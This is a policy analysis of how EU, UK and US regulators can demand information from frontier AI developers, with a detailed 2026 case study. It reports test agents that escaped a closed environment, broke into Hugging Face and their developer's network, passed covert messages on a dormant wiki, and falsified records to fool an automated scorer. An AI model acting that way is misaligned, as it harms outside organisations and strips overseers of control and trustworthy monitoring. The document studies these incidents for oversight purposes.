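The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

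A Commission spokesman said that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Not all of them were asked about security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security.

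Virkkunen did not name any company in August, but in October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, as Inside IT reported in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She also told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. That may be a fair use of limited staff time, but the AI Office will know about some models from formal written answers and about others from meetings, and the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare in a register.

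The security questions, as Virkkunen described them in her interview and in October speeches, covered:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by an AI;
- whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outside;
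- how the company monitors the use of a model after release.

These questions would help officials fill in the register's safeguards field. None of them, at least in her account, is about what the models can do. A company could answer them all fully without giving any results from a test of hacking or weapons knowledge. The AI Office may already have such results in the Model Reports that signatories of the Code of Practice must send it. If so, it had less reason to ask for them again.

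The Commission went further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations during testing that summer. It began with informal talks, which Commission officials confirmed on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

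In later, more pointed questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from reporting by the news outlet Rapporteur. Asking for the number of incidents is valuable because a company that had disclosed one break-in would have to say whether there were others or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

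Little is public about the replies. In early December a Commission spokesperson said that both companies had answered and that officials were assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October and cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

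#### Is a "simple request" binding?

The title of the August document matters because EU law elsewhere uses the same words for something weaker than an order. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can seek information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. It must reply to a formal decision, and can face a fine for silence and further penalties for each day of delay.

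Article 91 does not set out two forms in this way. It provides for a request, which the developer "shall" answer, and the Future of Life Institute lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine. Inside IT also describes the requests as binding. But Euractiv reports that the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one, and that the company risks a fine for silence only after that. The most likely explanation is that the AI Office has borrowed the competition lawyers' practice of asking politely first, while keeping the power to insist. Whether a developer can be fined for ignoring a first request may stay untested, since a large developer has little to gain from refusing.

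#### Who reads the answers

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported the figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, before the enforcement powers took effect. The office was then adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a May 2026 analysis by Christoph, calls the office significantly under-resourced. It cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

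The safety unit can ask good questions with a smaller staff than a developer's research department, but it needs enough specialists to notice when an answer avoids the question. The same specialists also have to read Model Reports and incident reports and hold the dialogues.

### Ofcom's information notices

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives a mature example of this power. The act makes Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for supervising social media, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom can send an information notice to any company that runs a regulated service, and to anyone else who appears to have relevant information or be able to obtain it. The notice must explain what Ofcom wants, why, in what form and by when. Ofcom often sends a draft first, so the company can say if it stores the data differently or does not hold it.

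Ofcom can require a company to hand over existing documents and to obtain or generate information. It can also ask to watch remotely as the company demonstrates how its systems work or tests them. It may require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer, who can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the company complies. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is a crime. The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

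When Ofcom lacks the expertise to judge an answer, it can call for a skilled person's report. An outside specialist examines the company at the company's expense and reports to Ofcom. Ofcom decides what the specialist examines, and it can appoint the specialist itself or require the company to appoint one that Ofcom has nominated or approved. Parliament took the idea from financial regulation, where supervisors have long used such reports to examine banks. Auditors under Illinois's act will do similar work from 2028, but each company will choose its own auditor, and the act fixes the scope in advance.

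#### When companies fail to answer, or answer wrongly

Even a regulator with strong powers may not get an answer. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board, for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not reply to either request. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers had already said that it would not pay, and it sued Ofcom in a US court. OpenAI or Google would find it much harder to refuse, because they have offices and paying customers in the UK, while 4chan is a small company with no British staff or assets.

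The two earlier cases are more relevant to AI developers because they involve large companies that did answer. Ofcom brought both under older rules for video-sharing platforms, which the Online Safety Act has since replaced. In 2023, for a report on child safety, Ofcom asked TikTok how many people used its parental controls. TikTok answered in September and told Ofcom in December that its figures were wrong. Ofcom had to leave the information out of its report, and in July 2024 it fined the company £1.875 million.

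The error in the OnlyFans case lasted longer. The site used software to estimate users' ages from their faces and asked anyone who looked too young for further proof. Its owner, Fenix International, told Ofcom in response to requests in 2022 and 2023 that the age threshold for this check was set at 23. It was actually set at 20. Fenix learned this from its technology supplier in January 2024 and told Ofcom later that month. Ofcom fined Fenix £1.05 million in March 2025.

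In both cases the regulator learned of the mistake from the company. Ofcom had asked for a specific number that someone at the company or its supplier could look up, and for about a year and a half it had no reason to doubt the answer on OnlyFans. Nobody can look up whether a frontier model can evade its developer's monitoring, so a wrong answer to that question could easily go uncorrected for longer.

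#### Can anyone in the UK send such a notice to a frontier developer?

As of December 2026, no UK body appears to have the power to demand information from frontier developers about the catastrophic risks of their models. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and has no statutory power to compel them. The government said in the July 2024 King's Speech that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models.

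Several regulators can demand information from an AI company, but for narrower reasons. Ofcom can send a notice to a company that runs a regulated service, such as a chatbot that searches the web, but only for Ofcom's own work on online safety. The Information Commissioner can demand information about the use of personal data, and the competition authority has its own powers over markets and mergers. Officials at these bodies would have trouble connecting their legal functions to the question of whether an unreleased model could break into a power company's network. The UK has plenty of experience writing such powers and could extend them to frontier AI without inventing a new procedure.

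### What American authorities can ask

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services regularly receives documents from AI developers but has no express power to question the developers about them. If an incident report says too little, the office can ask for more detail, but the developer may not provide it. The act gives the office no general right to demand the full assessment behind a quarterly summary or the text behind a redaction.

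New York's office could make a rule requiring every large developer to answer a standing question. But a rule takes months to make and applies to all of them, so it is a poor way to ask one company about one model. In Illinois, the auditor a company hires will have better access to its records than any other outsider, and the state will get only a redacted report.

The states' attorneys general have more power once they suspect that a company has broken the law. California's can subpoena documents and testimony while investigating, before filing a lawsuit, and New York's has similar powers when it suspects repeated illegality. The Illinois attorney general can issue subpoenas in consumer fraud cases, but it is less clear that this power would cover a breach of the new AI law. None of the three laws gives the attorney general a role in tracking risks over time, and a subpoena is poorly suited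 to an official who suspects no violation and only wants to know how capable a model is.

#### The federal requirement of 2023

For a little over a year, the federal government had a broader power. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until the department set its own threshold, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the number SB 53 later adopted, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations.

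Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to use these powers.

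In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent procedure. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had passed the threshold or planned to do so within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

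The proposal combined a reporting duty with an information request, which made it better suited to a register than either would be alone. Officials would have learned from the notification that a model was coming, in some cases before training began. They could then have asked every company the same questions about its tests and safeguards, and followed up quickly when an answer lacked detail. The EU also has both parts, in Articles 52 and 91, but no fixed quarterly schedule of questions.

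### Knowing what to ask

How useful an information request is depends on what the regulator already knows. The Commission asked detailed questions about break-ins after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them, and it asked about models that are harder to monitor after reports of such models. An official in June 2026 could have asked every developer whether a model had ever reached the internet from a closed test environment, but would have needed some reason to think of the question.

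Broad questions reduce this problem because the official does not need to know about any particular model or event to ask them. A regulator could ask each developer to list all the models it uses internally, every dangerous-capability test it has run on them, and every occasion on which a model exceeded its permissions. Article 91 leaves some room for such questions, but the Commission has to specify what it wants and tie the request to compliance with the act or to the scientific panel's work. A company asked for everything it knows about risk could reasonably object that the request did not specify what information was wanted.

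Regulators can also learn from people outside a company's management. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a reporting channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, Fortune reported. Interviewers can learn things that nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's doubts about a test.

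If a developer never tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers, a request for existing records will not produce the result. The regulator would learn that the evidence is missing and could record low confidence in the register. Ofcom could go further and require a company it regulates to generate the information. In the EU, Article 91 is less explicit about new work, so an Article 92 evaluation is the surer way to obtain a missing result. Companies may also respond to the power to demand information by writing less down. Rules on what they must document and keep, like those in the Code of Practice, make that harder but cannot cover every informal test.

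The limits of the AI Act also restrict what officials can ask. The act exempts research activities, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies' lawyers are right that the act does not apply, a developer could argue that a question about an unreleased model is not necessary for assessing compliance, because the act imposes no duty at that stage. Officials would then have the most difficulty asking about unreleased models, which are also the ones they know least about.

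## What did the reporting duties produce when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

An unreleased OpenAI model caused the most serious incident so far under these laws. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September the public had also learned of break-ins by Anthropic and Meta models, and of two earlier episodes involving OpenAI agents. California and the EU had reporting duties in force throughout, but most of what became public came from the companies' own announcements, Hugging Face and outside researchers.

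### From the first signs to OpenAI's announcement

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on 12 May, two months before the break-in, although OpenAI had not enabled them to communicate. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled the later security response did not know that the agents had made a message board, or how much it mattered.

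On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took down an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests of hacking skills. By 8 July the agents were online again. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems. They then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster.

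Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its security staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public, calling the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services.

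Federal officials heard about the OpenAI incident informally. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, and Senator Mark Warner had spoken with OpenAI employees, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The federal reporting requirement for AI developers had ended in January 2025, so it could not have prompted either.

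Once OpenAI's security staff understood what had happened, the company moved faster than the state laws would have required. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, so a period starting with the 19 July alert would have run until 3 August. New York's 72-hour period would have ended around 23 July if that law had been in force. But almost eight weeks had already passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert. Some employees saw warning signs in that time, and none of the four laws clearly required the company to report them.

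### Why California received no incident report

On 10 August the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law defines a critical safety incident in four parts, and the published facts fit some of them much better than others.

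The agents reached secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, so investigators had good reason to check what else the agents could have reached. None of the published accounts describes a theft of model weights, and such a theft would not have been reportable without a death or bodily injury.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both kinds of conduct, but the harm was far too small to qualify. No published account mentions deaths or injuries, or puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

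OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents had become possible with current models. An official could reasonably go further and call this one a loss of control, since the agents spent days attacking outside systems that no person had told them to attack. That label would make no difference under SB 53, which again requires death or bodily injury.

The part on **deception of the developer** requires no harm and comes closest to covering the incident. But the deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, and the conditions about evaluations and increased risk also apply.

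There was certainly some deception. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 7% of the records reviewed contained entries that agents had falsified. These falsifications were small experiments, mainly meant to fool the automated scorer that the agents believed would grade their work. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitoring system. But staff also rely on those records to find out what an agent did, so falsifying them could weaken monitoring whatever the agent's purpose.

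SB 53's exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI was running this test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether agents would falsify their own records.

The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute does not define how large an increase is material. A developer could argue that the break-in caused limited damage and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. An official could cite OpenAI's own conclusion that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Both readings seem defensible, so Snow's answer on this part of the definition was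 debatable, though he was clearly right about the other three. He gave that answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general rule, since the state gains little from treating an ordinary criminal's theft of an AI company's customer records as a frontier AI incident. But here the company's own model was the intruder, and a register of frontier AI risks would need to record that whether or not the damage was large. OpenAI itself asked California on 21 August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

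Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An official who has received no incident reports cannot tell from that alone whether there were no reportable incidents or companies failed to report them.

California may have received information about the break-in through its other confidential channel, the quarterly summaries of risk assessments on internal use. The break-in was mainly the work of an internal research model. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from using that model, and counted testing as internal use, a summary should have reached the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot check whether one did, and a quarterly summary would have been a slow way to learn about a break-in that lasted a few days.

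The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, separately announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company. The lawsuit blames the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

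Bonta may well get more from the subpoena than an incident report would have contained, since a developer can satisfy SB 53 with a short statement. But he served it to investigate one company, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The officials who would maintain a risk register might have to wait for the court case to learn what he found.

### What the European Commission heard

The Commission learned of the Hugging Face break-in slightly before the public did. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day. If its notice to the Commission mentioned Hugging Face, the notice must have arrived on one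 of those two days, well within the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

It is less certain that OpenAI was legally required to report. The official's words could describe anything from a phone call to a full report with a timeline and a root cause. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable, while Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell under the act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. If Küsters is right, OpenAI's early warning to the Commission was voluntary, and another developer could lawfully have said nothing.

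#### The German wiki

The next case was older but took longer to become public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers. The agents had used the site in the spring to pass messages to one another. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

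OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. It had handled Hugging Face as a conventional security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In both cases, agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not approved. But the company had an established routine for disclosing security incidents and was only beginning to write one for misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported that the new rules would cover behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment.

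News reports disagree about whether OpenAI filed an EU report on the wiki. On 7 September the Commission said it had received a formal incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when, according to Euronews (2026). The Next Web, citing Reuters, describes this as a report on the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office but not the wiki. Journalists were asking about the wiki when the Commission confirmed it had a report, so some of them may have mistaken an earlier report on the Hugging Face hack for one on the wiki. The Commission has not publicly settled the matter.

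The missing date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". A report filed in June would have given the AI Office a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. One filed in early September might have added little to what the researchers had already published. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty a wiki report would fall under. The agents stole nothing from the site and caused no measurable harm, as The Next Web points out, so the Code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm do not clearly apply.

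#### RubyGems

A week after the wiki findings, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious claim.

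A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law. The act probably required no report if the agents only did harmless things. Even if the researchers are right about the attempted exploit, the duty to report might depend on whether the attempt caused serious harm. Either way, officials would have had to read the researchers' account to learn how often models try to break into outside systems.

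#### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. Constantin reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mission Local describes both companies' incidents as unauthorised access to other organisations' live production systems, and reports that SB 53 did not cover them. The Commission official's remark on 31 July shows that Anthropic told Brussels before it told the public. The official mentioned only two companies, so the remark does not establish whether Meta did the same.

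OpenAI (2026) also announced on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond the boundaries of their tests. In mid-September it published its new reporting framework with more examples of misalignment. These disclosures are useful to officials, but each company chose when to disclose and in how much detail. A company that published nothing would look safer in a simple count of incidents.

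### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators unusually good access in some respects. They spent six days at its offices instead of the two they had first planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, let them question its researchers, and supplied more data when they asked. The investigators took no payment from the company, but they accepted free use of its models for their analysis.

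The investigation also had substantial limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They therefore did not examine the agents' first unauthorised messages in May or the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. On 29 July they agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned.

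They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how effectively the company investigated and fixed the problem. They also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Within a few weeks, the wiki and RubyGems findings had made the possibility of a wider pattern an obvious question.

OpenAI could remove any information from the report that was not already public. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows how hard it is to investigate a company that can decline to invite anyone next time.

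Officials filling in a register could use the report as outside evidence of what the agents did, but because of these limits they would have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how well the safeguards worked. The report also cannot settle what Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, called "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". No state or EU official had ordered the investigation, so nobody in government could insist on a wider scope.

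### What a register would have recorded, and when

The table shows what officials could have listed under "incidents so far" using only legally required reports, if they had kept a register entry for frontier models that break into outside networks without human direction. The EU column includes the notices from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it is still disputed whether the act required them.

| Incident | First public account | California incident report | EU notice or report |
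|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | None; the state judged it below the threshold | Notice from OpenAI before its announcement |
| Anthropic model and three organisations | Anthropic, by the end of July | None known; outside SB 53, according to Mission Local | Notice from Anthropic before its announcement |
| Meta model | Meta, days after OpenAI's announcement | None known; outside SB 53, according to Mission Local | None known |
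| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers on 4 September | None known; outside SB 53, according to Mission Local | Accounts conflict; no filing date published |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers on 11 September | None known | None by 18 September |

In California, the register's incident field would probably have stayed empty all year. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have filled it even if they had taken effect earlier, because they define a critical safety incident the same way California's does. Officials could have read about the break-ins in the news, but a register that accepted only mandatory reports would have listed the hazard with no known incidents.

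An EU register would have done better, with an entry for Hugging Face around 20 or 21 July and one for Anthropic by the end of the month. At best, the Hugging Face entry would have come about a day before OpenAI's public announcement. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack several days earlier, although it could not name the source. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which covered the attack without a compulsory filing. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's announcement, though its summary is AI-generated and only a few sentences long.

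Voluntary publications would also have supplied most of the detail. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its August account that the monitoring it used on many other internal tasks was not running during these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An official could enter that estimate in the safeguards field and note that it was the company's own. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to include anything so specific in an incident report, even if the hack had met the threshold.

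The register would have been least useful before the break-in, when a warning could still have helped. An official who reviewed the entry on 1 July would probably have found no incidents and might have kept the likelihood score low. By then, OpenAI employees had known for about a month that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and agents had already been posting on the German wiki.

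## Which models and events would a register built on filings leave out?

A register compiled from every compulsory filing of 2026 would have described the released models of a few American companies in some detail. It might have contained nothing on Chinese models that perform almost as well, and little on models the American companies had not yet released.

### Developers above and below the thresholds

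The largest American laboratories meet both of California's thresholds, for computing power and revenue. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among frontier model developers. All of them, counting DeepMind's parent company, have annual revenue far above $500 million. Amazon does too, so its duties depend on how much computing power it used to train models such as Ergo, whose weights it released on 1 December.

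California has no official list of these companies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that SB 53 has no registration requirement, unlike New York's act. Few companies had publicly disclosed passing the threshold of 10^26 operations when the law was signed, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Outsiders therefore have to estimate which companies have passed it. The research group Epoch AI has looked for models that score as well on standard tests as the weakest models known to have used more than 10^25 operations in training. This method becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because a high score no longer implies a large training run.

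The Chinese developer DeepSeek fell outside California's definition in October 2025 because its latest models were under the threshold, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). Yet US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is harder to classify. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 16 of its 896 specialised components, called experts, at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, the model would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations after about 6 trillion tokens. If only 50 billion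 were active, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 33 trillion tokens but California's only after about 330 trillion, so it could easily be covered in the EU but not in California.

The revenue test creates a different gap. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model, use it only for research and sell nothing. California would not require a framework or summaries of internal use from it, because only large developers must provide them. The start-up would not have to provide a transparency report either, because it had not released the model. It would only have to report critical safety incidents.

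### Foreign and downloadable models

The laws do not exclude foreign companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, and the EU's rules cover companies anywhere that place models on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that offering a model for download can count as placing it on the market. New York's act is narrower, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Collecting a report is harder when a company has no staff or assets in the jurisdiction, as Ofcom found with 4chan.

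Even a cooperative developer learns little about an open-weight model, one that people can download, after releasing it. People run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or stop them from removing safeguards. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, which may never happen with an open-weight model.

These open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service or its partners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

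The gap between open-weight and closed models may be somewhat wider for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months.

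When a closed developer reports that its model can break into a certain kind of network, officials can reasonably expect a downloadable model to do the same within a year, and could use this delay to raise the likelihood score in advance. But they could not assume that the downloadable model would have the closed developer's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

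#### What falling costs do to a fixed threshold

Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3's training converts computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor's did. US export controls had encouraged this kind of work. The company's president said it lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, one such improvement would reduce the requirement to 4 × 10^25, and three would reduce it to 6.4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

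Falling running costs also weaken the threshold, which counts only training. For the same money, a cheaper model can work on a problem for longer or run in more copies. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to update a Model Report when extra computing power at run time materially changes what a model can do, but only for models that the rules already cover.

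Companies are spending more on training, so a fixed threshold also covers more models each year. An article on the legal website JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those will no longer be near the frontier. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether to update the definitions. Raising the threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would leave out more of the capable models that are trained efficiently.

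### Models that developers have not released

A leading laboratory's most capable model is usually one the public cannot use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of security partners and, because of its hacking abilities, did not plan a general release. AISI considers the model's arrival one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen.

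Internal models can also be more dangerous than the same models in public use. Staff may give them access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, and may use versions trained to comply with any request. Outside testers may never see them. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since releasing them would help competitors. If so, a register based on public reports would fall further behind what the companies can do.

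#### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that never reaches the market?

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, which are working products that may contain one or more models. Article 2(1)(a) applies the act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems". For models, it mentions only "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents fall on providers of models, so a company could argue that a model it never sells creates no duties.

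Other provisions support this narrow reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used "for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, also interprets the act as regulating only models on the EU market.

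Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the case for a broader reading. A company that uses a model internally normally connects it to tools, data and other software, which turns it into a system. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Courts interpret the articles of an EU law with the help of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start. Recital 97 says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this reading, serious internal use brings the model under the act.

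Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption does not cover a model used to help build the company's next commercial product, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

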